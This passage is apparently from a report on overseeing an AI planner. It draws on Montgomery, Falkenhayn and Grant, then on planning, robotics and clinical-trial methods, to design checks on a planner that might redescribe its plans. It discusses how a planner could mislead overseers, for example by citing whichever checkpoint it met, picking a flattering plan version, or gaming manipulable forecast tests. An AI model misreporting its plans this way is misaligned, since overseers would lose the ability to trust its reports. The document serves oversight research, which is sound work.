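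In the same sentence he said that he had aimed to have his armies lined up on the Seine 90 days after D-Day (D+90) and that the first troops crossed it on D+75. The dates are for slightly different events, since one unit can cross a river before the others reach it, but the Allies were early.

According to C. P. Stacey's *The Plan of Attack*, a chapter of Canada's official history on Project 44's website, a British division had orders to capture Caen on D-Day. The British Second Army considered taking and keeping the city "vital to the Army plan." British and Canadian troops took the northern part on July 9 and the rest by July 18, six weeks after the landings.

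German resistance forced the delay. On June 7 a Canadian brigade came within sight of Carpiquet airfield, just west of Caen, which it should have reached the day before. In a later chapter on Project 44, Stacey describes how part of a German armored division then drove the brigade's leading troops back more than two miles. The Canadians needed a month to recover the ground.

The dispute is about what Montgomery did next. On June 11 he told Field Marshal Alan Brooke, the head of the British Army, that his general policy was to "pull the enemy on to Second Army" so that the Americans could expand more quickly. *Divided on D-Day* (2017), by the historians Gordon and Ramsay, calls this letter his first attempt to disguise a change of plan. It argues that he originally meant British and Canadian armor to take Caen at once, drive onto the open ground toward Falaise and continue toward the Seine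 and Paris. When that failed, the book argues, he settled for a battle of attrition and presented it as his strategy.

They also cite his briefing of May 15, 1944, to the senior Allied leaders in London. He said the Allies would have the foothold they wanted once they firmly held the area inside a road running from Granville on the west coast through Vire, Argentan and Falaise to Caen. He is unlikely to have described his aim that way if he was content to leave Caen in German hands for six weeks.

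Montgomery (1944) wrote on June 30, in *General Montgomery's Directive to Generals Bradley and Dempsey*, that his policy after securing a firm foothold "has always been" to draw the main enemy forces into battle on the eastern flank. He cited the eight German armored divisions in front of the Second Army as proof of success. He now directed the Second Army to capture Caen "as opportunity offers," and the sooner the better.

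### Checking the word "always"

On May 7, a month before D-Day, Montgomery's headquarters completed a forecast of how the campaign might develop, and sent it to the army commanders on May 18. One of its aims was to "contain the maximum enemy forces facing the Eastern flank" while the Allies thrust toward Rennes, in the west. The Second Army's orders, also written before D-Day, described its ultimate object as protecting the American flank, and ruled out a major advance until the Americans had captured the ports of Brittany. These orders are hard to reconcile with a plan for an early British dash to Paris, so Gordon and Ramsay are wrong to date the whole idea of holding the enemy in the east to June 11.

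But the May forecast doesn't fully support Montgomery either. It recommended containing the enemy in the east after the Allies had got through the *bocage*, the Norman country of small fields and high hedges. In June he was already applying the idea, while his troops were still fighting for a city they should have held by then. The forecast also gave him another way to win, a strong attack toward the Seine if the Germans weakened their eastern forces to oppose the Americans in Brittany.

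What Montgomery told his generals on April 7 also differs from his 1946 report. *Victory in the West*, the British official history (Ellis, Allen and colleagues, 1962), reports that the Second Army was to push its left out toward the river Touques and pivot on Falaise, about 20 miles beyond Caen. The detailed orders did have one British corps pivot on Caen at first, but its next pivot was Argences, to the southeast. The 1946 report keeps the turning movement but gives Caen, where Montgomery's army had stopped, as the only pivot.

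A claim that an operation went "exactly as planned" covers its purpose, its general scheme and its timetable, and each needs a separate judgment. Wartime records can therefore support one part of the claim and contradict another.

In the joint plan of February 1944, the purpose of the landings was to gain a foothold on the Continent for further offensives. The Allies gained it, and by the end of August they had also destroyed most of the German army in Normandy. Someone who asked only whether Montgomery's changes served the commander's intent would find little to criticize.

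The scheme to hold in the east and break out in the west survived in outline, but its details changed a good deal. The May forecast relied heavily on building a port at Quiberon Bay in Brittany, a project the Allies later abandoned. In August they tried to trap the Germans by turning north to Argentan, a much shorter movement than the sweep to the Seine. That idea owed a lot to the American general Omar Bradley. In his history's summary chapter, also on Project 44, Stacey calls a 1947 version of Montgomery's claim "a considerable exaggeration" but accepts that the broad conception remained his. Stacey also finds it odd that commanders are so proud of carrying out a plan to the letter, when adjusting to events may take more skill.

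The timetable was wrong almost everywhere.

| Event in Normandy | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Capture of Caen | D-Day | D+33 for the north of the city, D+42 for the rest |
| Capture of Cherbourg | About D+15 | About D+21 |
| Americans at Avranches | About D+20 | About D+55 |
| Allies at the Seine | D+90 | First crossing on D+75 |

The Allies reached Avranches, where the wheel toward the Seine was supposed to begin, about five weeks late, then covered the remaining distance in about three weeks. They could move that quickly because Hitler had made his armies fight in Normandy until too little was left to hold the river. Allied planners had assumed that they might have to fight hard for the crossings. The accurate forecast for reaching the Seine therefore does not vindicate the earlier forecast dates, because the errors had different causes and happened to offset each other.

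Ellis and colleagues defend Montgomery on dates, arguing that he never committed to a detailed long-range forecast and that the lines on the planning maps were mainly meant to help supply officers work out what the armies would need. In the letter he sent with the May forecast, he warned that the situation "cannot be predicted accurately at the present moment." This is a good reason to treat the map lines as guesses, but also a reason not to say that everything went exactly as planned, because a plan without firm dates can't have been exactly right about them. Taking Caen on D-Day, however, was more than a guess, since a division landed with orders to do it.

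An overseer could divide a planner's claim in the same way, into purpose, scheme and dates. On day 10 of the invented operation, the supply route might still open by day 30, so the purpose is intact. The overseer can tell whether the scheme has changed by checking whether the upstream crossing is among the filed branches. The planner has missed both its dates. If the overseer asks about the dates and the planner replies that the operation is still serving its purpose, that may be true, but it doesn't answer the question.

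### What Montgomery's superiors could see in July

People judging Montgomery at the time had less evidence than historians do. On July 18 he launched Operation Goodwood, an attack by three armored divisions from the bridgehead east of Caen. His headquarters announced that the troops had broken through. *The Times* reported armored forces in open country, then a week later had to explain that "break-through" had only a limited meaning. The attack had ended by July 21 with the German defenses still in place. The British lost 271 tanks in the first two days, though the crews could recover and repair many of them.

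Ellis and colleagues, who strongly favor Montgomery, admit that this was part of a pattern. His operations in these weeks never reached the ground he had named, yet each time he said he was satisfied. They explain that others judged each attack by the ground it gained, while he judged it by what it did for his long-term plan, and they find it hard to understand why he saw no need to tell people this. Air Chief Marshal Arthur Tedder, deputy to the supreme commander Dwight Eisenhower, didn't give him the benefit of the doubt. On July 23 he wrote to Eisenhower, "I have no faith in such a plan," referring to the plan to hold the Germans in the east.

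Tedder was wrong about the result. Within days the Americans broke out in the west, through country where he had thought a rapid advance unlikely. But he had reason to be suspicious, because Montgomery expressed satisfaction whatever happened, and Tedder learned a little less from it each time.

The written aim of Goodwood was one of two kinds of evidence that could have helped him more. The aim was to gain a good bridgehead over the river Orne and to wear down the German armor until it was of no further use to the enemy. By that standard the attack partly succeeded. The bridgehead grew, but the German armor remained a strong force.

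The other evidence was the movement of German troops, which Montgomery didn't control and couldn't redescribe. From July 3 until about the end of Goodwood, the Americans met one new infantry division, part of another and a weak armored division, while four new infantry divisions arrived opposite the British. German war diaries, which the Allies could read only later, show that German commanders considered the British attack the more dangerous one. The scheme was working, but this doesn't show when Montgomery adopted it, because the Germans had their own reasons to defend the shortest road to Paris and would probably have sent armor to Caen whatever he intended.

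Eisenhower met Montgomery about once a week and read his orders, yet seems to have misunderstood his plan. In his postwar report, Eisenhower described Goodwood as a drive toward the Seine and Paris. Ellis and colleagues doubt that he ever fully grasped the plan. So an overseer can misread a human planner even when they speak the same language, meet regularly and have the plan in writing. Montgomery could have cleared up the confusion by explaining himself, but explanation would be a much less reliable remedy with a superhuman plan.

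More recent defenders go further than the official historians. In *Caen, Cobra and Confusion*, a master's thesis at the University of Huddersfield, Harrison (2023) argues that people misunderstood the plan from the start, and that dislike of Montgomery's personality has distorted the history since. In Harrison's view, Caen helped the Allies even while the Germans held it, because the fighting there kept reinforcements away from the Americans. Airfields were one of the main reasons for wanting the ground southeast of the city, but Harrison finds that the shortage of airstrips didn't reduce Allied air cover. Nigel Hamilton, Montgomery's official biographer, also defended the strategy of fighting in the east to free the Americans in the west.

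These arguments show that missing Caen did less harm than the critics suppose, but not that anyone meant to miss it. The historian Carlo D'Este, a leading critic, wrote that taking the city on schedule would have needed "some sort of miracle." If so, the troops did about as well as anyone could have expected, and the fault was in the forecast. If a planner made the same mistake, it would have handled the battle reasonably well, but its overseer would have reason to put less trust in the next date it forecast.

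Accounts also differ on whether casualties exceeded the forecast. Gordon and Ramsay report that British infantry casualties were 80 percent higher than estimated, while Ellis and colleagues find that total Allied casualties to the end of August were well below the forecast. Both can be true, since the infantry did most of the close fighting. Because either side can choose the forecast that suits its case, an overseer has good reason to decide beforehand which casualty figure will count.

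### Falkenhayn and the missing memorandum

The argument about Montgomery is over how to read the plans, but with Falkenhayn, the chief of the German General Staff from 1914 to 1916, it is over whether the most important document existed before the battle.

German troops attacked near the French fortress city of Verdun on February 21, 1916, and the fighting lasted until December. By common estimates, the French suffered about 377,000 casualties and the Germans about 337,000, and neither side gained much ground. In his postwar memoirs, Erich von Falkenhayn, who had been the German chief of staff, printed a memorandum that he said he had given to the Kaiser around Christmas 1915. It proposed attacking a place that the French would feel compelled to hold. It predicted that France would send in every man it had, and that its army would bleed to death whether or not the Germans reached their objective.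 If the French gave the place up instead, the damage to their morale would be enormous.

Falkenhayn's plan for Verdun was nearly unfalsifiable, in Popper's sense, because taking Verdun, failing to take it, and a French retreat would all have counted as success. To make it a real forecast, he would have had to state how many men each side would lose. His memoirs do give a ratio of five French casualties for every two German ones, but common estimates put it at about eleven for every ten.

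Nobody has found an original of Falkenhayn's memorandum. German official historians looked for it between the wars, before bombing destroyed most of the Prussian army's files in 1945, so the bombing doesn't fully explain its absence. One of those historians, Wolfgang Foerster, already doubted Falkenhayn's account. The historian Gerd Krumeich argues that Falkenhayn made the document up to justify a failure, and that bleeding the French became the aim only after the attempt to take Verdun had failed. Paul Jankowski, in *Verdun* (2014), also treats it as written later. The attacking army's orders partly support these doubts, since they set the capture of the fortress as the goal.

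Robert Foley makes the best case for Falkenhayn in *German Strategy and the Path to Verdun* (2005), and it doesn't depend on the memorandum being genuine. In November 1914 Falkenhayn told the German chancellor that Germany could not defeat Russia, France and Britain together, and he looked for ways to wear down one of them until it made peace. Hans von Plessen, a general in the Kaiser's entourage, noted in his diary in December 1915 that Falkenhayn had briefed the Kaiser on an attack at Verdun. Officers who had worked with Falkenhayn said after the war that he had aimed at attrition.

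These sources deserve different weights. Plessen wrote his diary before the battle, when there was no failure to excuse, so it is good evidence that Falkenhayn proposed the offensive to the Kaiser at about the time he later gave. It can't establish the memorandum's wording. The officers' testimony bears directly on the question, but they gave it after Falkenhayn's version had become well known, and some of them had reputations to protect. The conversation of 1914 is early and reliable but was not about Verdun. Foley is probably right that attrition was part of Falkenhayn's thinking before the battle, and those who doubt the memorandum's authenticity are probably right too.

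Foley also points out that the way the Germans expected to wear the French down changed during the battle. At first they planned to seize the heights on the east bank of the Meuse quickly and place their artillery there. The French would then have to counterattack uphill into the guns and would take most of the losses. The Germans failed to take the heights. By about April 1916 they were doing much of the attacking themselves, and Falkenhayn was counting on continuous fighting to wear the French down faster than his own army.

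Both were plans to bleed the French, so a spokesman could have said in May that the strategy had not changed, and been correct about its purpose. But defending a captured ridge is very different from attacking the next ridge every week, and there was no obvious reason for the second plan to produce lopsided losses. In early April Falkenhayn wrote to the army at Verdun that if a renewed attack could not reach the heights, he was ready to accept that the offensive had failed. That letter is hard to reconcile with a memorandum in which the French bleed to death whether or not the Germans reach their objective.

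As a precaution, the planner should record in each branch how a course of action is supposed to work as well as what it is supposed to achieve. If the planner in the invented operation filed "wear down the defenders of the bridge," almost any fighting near the bridge would fit. If it filed "take the north bank by day 4, so that the defenders must counterattack across open ground," the overseer could see on day 5 that this mechanism no longer applied, even if the planner still described its aim in the same words.

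### Grant's letters from Vicksburg

Defenders of a puzzling plan often cite Grant's march on Vicksburg, the Confederate fortress on the Mississippi. On April 8, 1863, his subordinate Sherman wrote to Grant's headquarters, urging that the army return to northern Mississippi and advance overland. In letters to his family that month, Sherman called Grant's idea of moving the army down the far bank and crossing below the city one of the most hazardous and desperate moves of the war. The city surrendered on July 4.

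Two decades later, Grant wrote in his memoirs that he had been considering the move below Vicksburg all winter. His army had spent those months digging canals and pushing boats through flooded bayous to find another way around the city, and he claimed he had never had much confidence in these experiments. His letters from the time are more hopeful. In February, for example, he told General James McPherson that a route through Lake Providence would probably be the most practical way to get around Vicksburg.

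This looks like a small case of later redescription, though the letter doesn't prove it. Grant may also have been thinking about the southern route, and he had a reason to sound hopeful if he wanted his men to keep digging in cold water. Without a recorded probability for each route, nobody can now tell how much he expected of any of them.

The change that decided the campaign is much better documented. In April Grant meant to seize Grand Gulf, a river port below Vicksburg, and send part of his army south to help General Nathaniel Banks take Port Hudson. The two armies would then move against Vicksburg. On April 29 Union gunboats failed to silence the batteries at Grand Gulf, so Grant crossed the river farther downstream the next day and beat a Confederate force near Port Gibson on May 1. He then learned that Banks could not reach Port Hudson for some time and would bring fewer men than Grant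 had hoped.

On May 3 Grant wrote to Henry Halleck, the general in chief in Washington, that he would follow the enemy at once and, if things went on as well as they had begun, would not stop until he had Vicksburg. A week later he wrote to Banks that he had intended to send troops to Port Hudson, but that after meeting the enemy near Port Gibson he had followed them and would lose too much by retracing his steps.

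Grant's report of the change was about as good as an overseer could ask for. He stated the old intention, admitted that he had dropped it and gave reasons that Banks could check against his own army's position. He told this to a general who outranked him and was waiting for the troops, before anyone knew how the campaign would end. He did not claim to have foreseen any of it. The change was also a much larger departure than the planner's upstream crossing, since it reversed the order of the campaign's two main objectives.

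The letters also show that Grant did not simply leave his supply lines behind, as the popular story has it. Sherman identified the plan's main risk in early May, when he warned Grant that a single road could not supply the whole army. Grant replied on May 9 that he didn't expect to bring up full rations. He would haul what hard bread, coffee and salt he could and make the country furnish the rest. The two men therefore disagreed about whether farms in that part of Mississippi held enough food for an army of that size in May, a question an outsider could have examined.

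President Lincoln, Grant's most senior overseer, had also disagreed with him. On July 13 he wrote to Grant that he had thought the army should go down the river and join Banks, and had feared that turning north was a mistake. "You were right, and I was wrong," he told him. The surrender of Vicksburg showed that Grant's choice had worked, but not that joining Banks would have failed. Grant may also have had some help from Confederate generals who disagreed about whether to defend the city or save the army.

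### Where the papers run out

In all three cases the papers were most useful where they were most specific. Nobody disputes that Montgomery's troops were supposed to take Caen on D-Day, because the orders named a place and a day. Historians still argue over his general scheme because its wording fits more than one way the battle could have gone. None of the commanders attached probabilities to his forecasts, so we cannot tell whether the planners thought the chance of missing Caen on the first day was one in ten or one in two.

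Much of what mattered was also never written down. Montgomery usually settled his orders in conversation with Bradley and Miles Dempsey, the commander of the Second Army, and nobody took notes. Even official historians with full access to the archives can't say who contributed what. A planner could log every exchange, and the log would be useful if the planner couldn't edit it and someone else chose which entries to compare with events.

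We can't tell from these battles how often commanders redescribe their plans. The battles are famous partly because people have quarreled about them, and for each there are hundreds of forgotten operations in which a colonel missed his objective and wrote a report whose honesty nobody has checked. To estimate how often claims of foresight are true, an overseer would need a sample of ordinary operations.

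Winning also changed how people treated the claims. Montgomery and Grant won, and many readers accepted their versions for years. Falkenhayn lost, and historians have searched the archives for his memorandum and doubted that it ever existed. The doubt is justified, but he might have faced much less of it if he had forced France to make peace in 1916. Knowing the outcome also affects how people read earlier documents. The plans of April and May 1944 stayed the same, but Montgomery's claim to be following them looked weak to many at Eisenhower's headquarters on July 20, with Goodwood stalled in the mud. It looked strong on August 20, with Allied troops across the Seine.

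## Whether rules for changing course can be set in advance

Before D-Day, Montgomery's headquarters wrote down one change to its plan, an attack toward the Seine if the Germans weakened their eastern forces. If Montgomery had made that attack, nobody could have accused him of inventing it afterwards. An overseer could ask a planner to write down the conditions for every change it can think of, and would then have to take fewer changes on trust. Defense analysts, robot programmers and medical researchers have tried to write such rules, and their experience suggests how much the rules can cover.

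### Listing what a plan depends on

In the late 1980s the research organization RAND was helping the U.S. Army think about warfare up to 30 years ahead. Planners usually extended current trends into one most likely future, a method that worked badly once the Cold War ended. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) proposed starting instead with the plan's own assumptions.

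Planners first list the assumptions about the future that the plan rests on, and keep those whose failure would force a significant change. They then ask what could plausibly make each one fail before the plan ends. For every assumption that could fail, they choose *signposts*, which are events or thresholds that clearly show it becoming more or less secure. They also choose *shaping actions*, which are meant to control whether the assumption fails, and *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure. To find hedging actions, planners imagine that the assumption has already failed and plan again from there, which is also a good way to write branches.

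Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates this with a dinner on a restaurant patio. A forecast of rain is a signpost, phoning ahead for a table is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbor's car in case one's own breaks down is a hedging action. In the invented operation, the planner might list the assumptions that about 300 enemy soldiers defend the bridge and that the river upstream will stay low enough to cross. A patrol's count of 600 defenders would be a signpost.

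Good signposts can be hard to find. In one future the Army studied, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. Dewar and colleagues concluded that even UN intervention in all of the next seven conflicts would not be an unambiguous sign of this change. New weapons were easier to watch for, because a country usually demonstrates a technology some time before its troops receive it. A river gauge is a clear signpost, but "enemy morale is weakening" is ambiguous, like the UN interventions.

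Unnoticed assumptions are often the dangerous ones. Dewar describes a manufacturing company whose plans in late 2000 assumed that the economy would keep booming. Its head of planning seemed taken aback when outsiders pointed this out, and the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn. The outsiders spotted the assumption without needing to be better at manufacturing than the company. An overseer might likewise find a gap in a superhuman planner's list of assumptions without being able to draw up the plan, though the plan may also rest on assumptions that no human would think to look for.

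Little hard evidence shows that the method improves plans. Dewar and colleagues concede that following a single plan over time proves nothing about the method unless a competing plan runs alongside it. They judge the method by whether planners find it useful, which does not show that it leads to better plans.

### Tracing a change to a failed condition

Programmers have attached conditions to the steps of robots' plans since the early 1970s, starting with a robot called Shakey. A program finds the conditions by working backwards from the goal. If a truck is to deliver a package by driving to the depot, the package must be on board before the drive, and the truck and package must be in the same place before loading. Each step gets a list of facts that must be true for the rest of the plan to work. As the robot acts, it checks these lists against the world and ignores changes that don't affect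 anything listed. If a listed fact turns out to be false, the robot looks for another point in the plan from which it can continue, and replans only if there is none.

In 2007, Fritz and McIlraith's *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* extended the method to check whether a plan is still the best one as well as whether it still works. Their program keeps the alternatives the planner considered, with a formula for the cost of each. In an invented example, a buyer can pay 10 to reach one market and 5 for each item there, or 20 to reach a second market and 4 for each item. For five items, the first market is cheaper, at 35 against 40. If the order grows to fifteen items, the second becomes cheaper, at 80 against 85, and the buyer should change the plan. A price change at a third market that appears in none of the formulas makes no difference.

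Fritz and McIlraith tested the program on 2,574 disturbed versions of such shopping problems. In 1,785 cases it confirmed that the original plan was still the best, and in 105 the plan no longer worked. The program couldn't settle the other 684 without planning again, and in 340 of those the original plan proved to be still the best. So about 83 percent of the disturbances required no change. That figure won't apply to war, because the researchers altered the facts systematically, whereas an enemy looks for the changes that do the most damage.

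The method lets an overseer ask which recorded condition failed when the planner claims that events forced it to change the plan. If the planner moves the crossing upstream because 600 soldiers defend the bridge instead of 300, it can point to that condition and a patrol can check the number. If every condition still holds, the planner must have had some other reason and should explain it.

A change can also follow from good news, such as a second bridge that turns out to be undefended. *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, by Veloso, Pollack and Cox, describes a system that monitors the reasons behind its planning decisions, including its reasons for rejecting alternatives. If the planner recorded that it had rejected the second bridge because of its garrison, and the garrison leaves, the overseer can see why the plan should change. *A Rationale-Driven Team Plan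 Representation for Autonomous Intra-Robot Replanning* (Cooksey and Veloso, 2018) goes further and links the reason for each action to the kinds of replanning a robot may use when that reason fails.

Plans can also leave fewer changes to explain if they fix only the order that matters. In *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression*, Muise, McIlraith and Beck compared such plans with ones that fix the order of every step. On standard test problems, the looser plans were up to 2.5 times as robust. If a plan requires fuel to arrive before the crossing but doesn't specify which company moves first, the planner doesn't have to justify two companies swapping places.

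Watching a plan's preconditions takes resources, as *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (2013) points out. A drone watching the river, for example, can't also watch the enemy reserve. The preconditions most worth watching are those that might well fail and whose failure would change what the force does.

A more serious limit is that Fritz and McIlraith's program assumes that its model of how actions work is correct and that only the facts can change. A military planner may be wrong about how the enemy reacts to being outflanked. Every condition on its list could then hold while the plan failed, so the overseer needs checkpoints as well as conditions.

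### What medical researchers may change during a trial

Drug trials have the strictest rules about changing course. In an *adaptive* trial, researchers may change the design in response to the results so far, but only in ways they described before the trial began. They might stop early, enroll more patients or drop the less promising of two doses. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline that drug regulators and companies wrote jointly, leaves unplanned changes out of its scope, however sensible.

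The rules are strict because researchers who can adjust a trial as they go are more likely to mistake luck for a real effect. If they change the number of patients after seeing the apparent size of the effect, and then use the ordinary statistics, they can more than double the chance of concluding that a useless drug works. Trials stopped early for good results also tend to overestimate the benefit, because they stop when the figures happen to be extreme.

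A planner that chooses its evidence as it goes has the same advantage. In the invented operation, the checkpoint for the upstream crossing had a likelihood ratio of 2.25, because the planner had a 0.90 chance of meeting it if the plan was working and a 0.40 chance if the plan was failing. Suppose the planner sets three such checkpoints, independent given the outcome, and afterwards cites whichever one it met. The chance of meeting at least one is 99.9 percent if the plan is working, but also 78 percent if it is failing, so meeting at least one has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. If the overseer had required all three in advance, meeting them all would have a ratio of about 11.

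The guideline still leaves room for judgment. Researchers might plan to continue with the more effective of two doses, then find that both work equally well but the higher one has an unexpected safety problem. They may choose the lower dose if their statistical method allows it, but they should have acknowledged in the plan that they might deviate and outlined what might justify it. If the statistics are valid only when the researchers follow the rule exactly, they must state this in the protocol. An overseer could similarly mark some of a planner's rules as binding and others as advice.

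In clinical trials, an independent committee usually reviews the interim results so that the company running the trial doesn't see which treatment is ahead. This safeguard only partly transfers to a military plan, because the planner has to see how the battle is going. But someone else can decide whether an event that permits a change of plan has happened. For example, if the planner may cross upstream only when the enemy reserve has stayed put, the intelligence staff should be the ones to report where the reserve is.

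Clinical trials also have randomly assigned control groups and often hundreds of patients. A single military operation has neither, so setting its rules in advance can't give an overseer a comparable guarantee about error rates.

### When nobody compares the results with the promises

Researchers must publicly register most clinical trials and state beforehand which outcomes they will measure. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested how well this works. It covered all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, and compared each trial's reported outcomes with those in its protocol or registry entry from before the trial started.

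Fifty-eight of the 67 trials had discrepancies that needed correcting. The researchers correctly reported 76 percent of the main outcomes they had promised and 55 percent of the secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without saying they were new, an average of more than five per trial.

The standard they missed was lenient. All five journals were listed as endorsing the CONSORT reporting guidelines, which let researchers change their outcomes after a trial begins if the published report discloses and explains each change. Goldacre and colleagues counted every disclosed change as correct, without judging the reasons. They also added two outcomes to their own study at the end and said so. Neither CONSORT nor the study required trials to keep their original outcomes, so the objection from editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship"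 didn't apply to either.

For each of the 58 trials, the team sent the journal a letter listing the discrepancies. The journals published 23 of the letters, with a median delay of 99 days, and two journals published none. *The New England Journal of Medicine* replied that interested readers could compare the documents for themselves, which had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial.

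Public commitments are therefore not enough unless someone has the job of checking them and the authority to have the result acknowledged. A correction that took 99 days would arrive more than two months after a 30-day operation had ended. The study had no comparison group of unregistered trials, so it can't show how much worse reporting would be without registries. It also didn't assess how many of the changes were meant to mislead.

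For one trial, the team found, in two registries and a protocol, three different sets of promised outcomes from the same period. A planner with several versions of its plan on file could pick the most flattering one. EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline on adaptive designs* includes a request for clearer expectations about version control and auditability, and a military record would need both.

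### A trigger table for the invented operation

Armies already plan some of their decisions in advance. Byerly's *Flattening the Decision Cycle in Tactical Units* describes a *decision point* as an event or a place on the battlefield that requires a tactical decision. It establishes only when the commander must decide, and a branch, or contingency plan, supplies a possible answer. For a planner whose reasoning nobody can follow, the overseer could pair decision points with branches in a table and require a forecast for each pair.

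| Event in the invented operation | Permitted change | Revised chance of success | Person to be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy still holds the bridge after day 6 | Scout and prepare the upstream crossing | 0.40 | Commander |
| Force holds the bridge, reserve moving east by day 10 | Start clearing the route at once | 0.94 | Commander and supply officer |
| Force holds the bridge, reserve still in place on day 10 | Leave a battalion to guard the bridge | 0.61 | Commander |
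| Enemy holds the bridge, reserve moving east by day 10 | Cross upstream, if the commander approves | 0.64 | Commander |
| Enemy holds the bridge, reserve still in place on day 10 | Cross upstream, if the commander approves | 0.16 | Commander and the superior who approved the operation |
| After both misses, no battalion across upstream by day 14 | Try the ford farther north, if the superior approves | 0.03 | Commander and superior |

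The forecasts follow from the probabilities the planner filed for its checkpoints, so it can't choose more comforting forecasts on the day. The same crossing appears in two rows with very different chances of success. An overseer who knew only that the crossing was a planned branch would miss that difference.

The last row is the most useful. A planner that had lost the bridge and then stalled at the upstream crossing could still make the northern ford sound promising, especially by offering a new date for opening the route. With the table, the commander would have known before day 1 that an operation in that position had about a 3 percent chance of succeeding on time. The commander might still try the ford, but the planner couldn't present it as an ordinary adjustment. A stopping rule could use the same events and forecasts.

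### Events that nobody listed

No table of rules set in advance will cover every situation. Twenty true-or-false facts can combine in more than a million ways, which is why Fritz and McIlraith dismiss plans that provide for every possible situation as infeasible. Dewar also accepts that planners can't identify every way a plan might fail.

People are also poor at deciding which possibilities to leave out. The Army once assumed it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed in several ways, and the disappearance of the Soviet threat did not look like the most plausible of them, but it happened. Dewar and colleagues therefore advise planners not to shorten the list of possibilities too early.

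It may be easier to list in advance the reasons for changing a plan than the change itself. Grant turned on Vicksburg first only after dropping a plan that clearly depended on the gunboats succeeding at Grand Gulf and on Banks arriving in time with enough men. A staff officer could have written down both assumptions in April 1863, and both failed within weeks. An overseer could then have seen why Grant needed a new plan, even though no branch of the old plan described the one he chose.

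The planner can also forecast how often its list will fall short. Suppose it gives a 0.15 chance that some event outside the table will force a major change. One such event would be weak evidence against the forecast, but if it happened in six of ten similar operations, the overseer should conclude that the planner understood these operations less well than it claimed. If 0.15 were the right probability, six or more would occur in only about one in 700 sets of ten.

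### An enemy who learns the triggers

Writing the rules down creates a new danger, because an enemy who obtained the table would know where the force would cross if it lost the bridge and could have guns waiting there. The enemy could also fake the events that trigger a change. Sending a column of trucks east on day 9 with plenty of radio traffic might persuade the force to start clearing the route while the real reserve waited beside it. Dewar and colleagues mention false messages from an enemy as one reason to prefer signposts that are hard to counterfeit. The overseer could require evidence that the reserve's fuel and artillery had moved as well, since an enemy that moved them would lose much of what it hoped to gain by the trick.

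Drug trials can reveal information in a similar way. If a trial enrolls more patients partway through, anyone who knows the rule for choosing the number can work out the confidential interim result. The FDA draft suggests rules that prescribe the same change for a wide range of results, with the details in a confidential appendix. In the invented operation, an enemy who saw boats arriving upstream on day 7 could infer that the force had given up on the bridge. The enemy could not infer this if the force sent boats there on day 2 whatever happened.

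The table can also leave the final choice to chance. Suppose the enemy can guard only one of two crossing sites, and an attack has a 0.30 chance of success at a guarded site and 0.70 at an unguarded one. If the force always uses the same site and the enemy knows it, its chance of success is 0.30. If the force picks a site by coin toss, the enemy can do no better than guess, and the chance rises to 0.50. The overseer can still check afterwards that the force used one of the two permitted sites.

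None of these measures helps much if the whole file leaks, so the force has to keep the table from most of its own people. This secrecy makes the table harder to use for judging the planner, because outsiders can't check it.

### Sealed records and long lists

The usual answer is to give a dated copy to a body that has no stake in the plan's reputation, such as an inspector outside the operation's chain of command. The headquarters can also compute a *hash* of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character, and circulate the code widely. The code doesn't reveal the plan as long as the file includes enough random text that nobody can guess its contents and check the guess against the code. When the headquarters later reveals the file, anyone with the code can confirm that it is the original.

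A hash proves that a file existed on a certain date, but not that it was the only file. A planner could seal one plan that predicted losing the bridge and another that predicted taking it, then open whichever turned out right. The inspector therefore has to accept only one current version, keep all earlier ones and log every change. Staffs normally continue writing branches after an operation begins, and the log would show whether the planner filed a branch before or after the event it covers. As COMPare suggests, the inspector also needs to compare the file with events within hours and report directly to someone who can act on the result.

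A sealed list of branches could still be long enough to excuse anything, unless every branch has a probability. The probabilities of all possible courses of events can't add up to more than 1, so a planner that spreads its forecast over 5,000 equally likely courses can hardly say that it expected the one that happened. In the invented operation, the planner gave missing both checkpoints a probability of 0.05. If another AI system had given it 0.20, both would have listed the possibility, but the other system would have forecast it four times as well.

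### Changes that no branch covers

Regulators exclude unplanned changes from the definition of an adaptive clinical trial, but the CONSORT guidelines for reporting trials accept any change that researchers disclose and explain. An overseer of a military plan needs a rule between these two. Forbidding unplanned changes would get soldiers killed, and accepting every explained change would favor planners that are good at explaining.

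For a change outside the table, the planner could be required to name the assumption that failed or the opportunity that appeared, with evidence that someone else can check. It would also state its earlier forecast and set a new checkpoint a few days away. A person would have to approve the change before the planner committed troops, unless the force was under attack and had to move at once. Grant's letter to Banks would meet most of this standard.

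The overseer should also require evidence for the new course's forecast. Suppose that after both misses, with the chance of success at 0.16, the planner proposes a night crossing that isn't in any branch and gives it a 0.60 chance. The planner may be right, but nothing it filed beforehand supports the number. The overseer could let the crossing go ahead while keeping 0.16 as the official figure until the planner meets a new checkpoint. Meeting that checkpoint would justify 0.60 only if it was about eight times as likely when the plan was working as when it was failing. This rule will undervalue a brilliant improvisation for a few days, but if the planner's only evidence is its own confidence, the overseer can't yet distinguish it from a planner that has run out of ideas.

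## Whether forecast tests can expose a planner that does not know

A planner that has run out of ideas can still give a probability for every checkpoint. If it has planned enough operations, the overseer can score those probabilities without understanding the plans. Statisticians and economists have studied this kind of scoring, usually with weather forecasters as the example, and found that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass many of the obvious tests.

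### A tester and an expert

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, call the tester Alice and the expert Bob. Every day it either rains or stays dry. Bob claims to know the odds of rain, and Alice knows nothing about how weather works. Before the first day, Bob gives Alice a *theory*, which states the probability of rain the next day after every possible history of wet and dry days. Alice's test is a rule for which sequences of weather would make her reject the theory.

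A good test should almost never reject a Bob who knows the odds. It should also put an ignorant Bob at risk of failing, even if he knows the test's rule and tries to beat it. A test is *manipulable* if an ignorant Bob can randomize his choice of theory so that he will very probably pass whatever the weather. Alice then knows the result before the first day, so she learns nothing by running the test.

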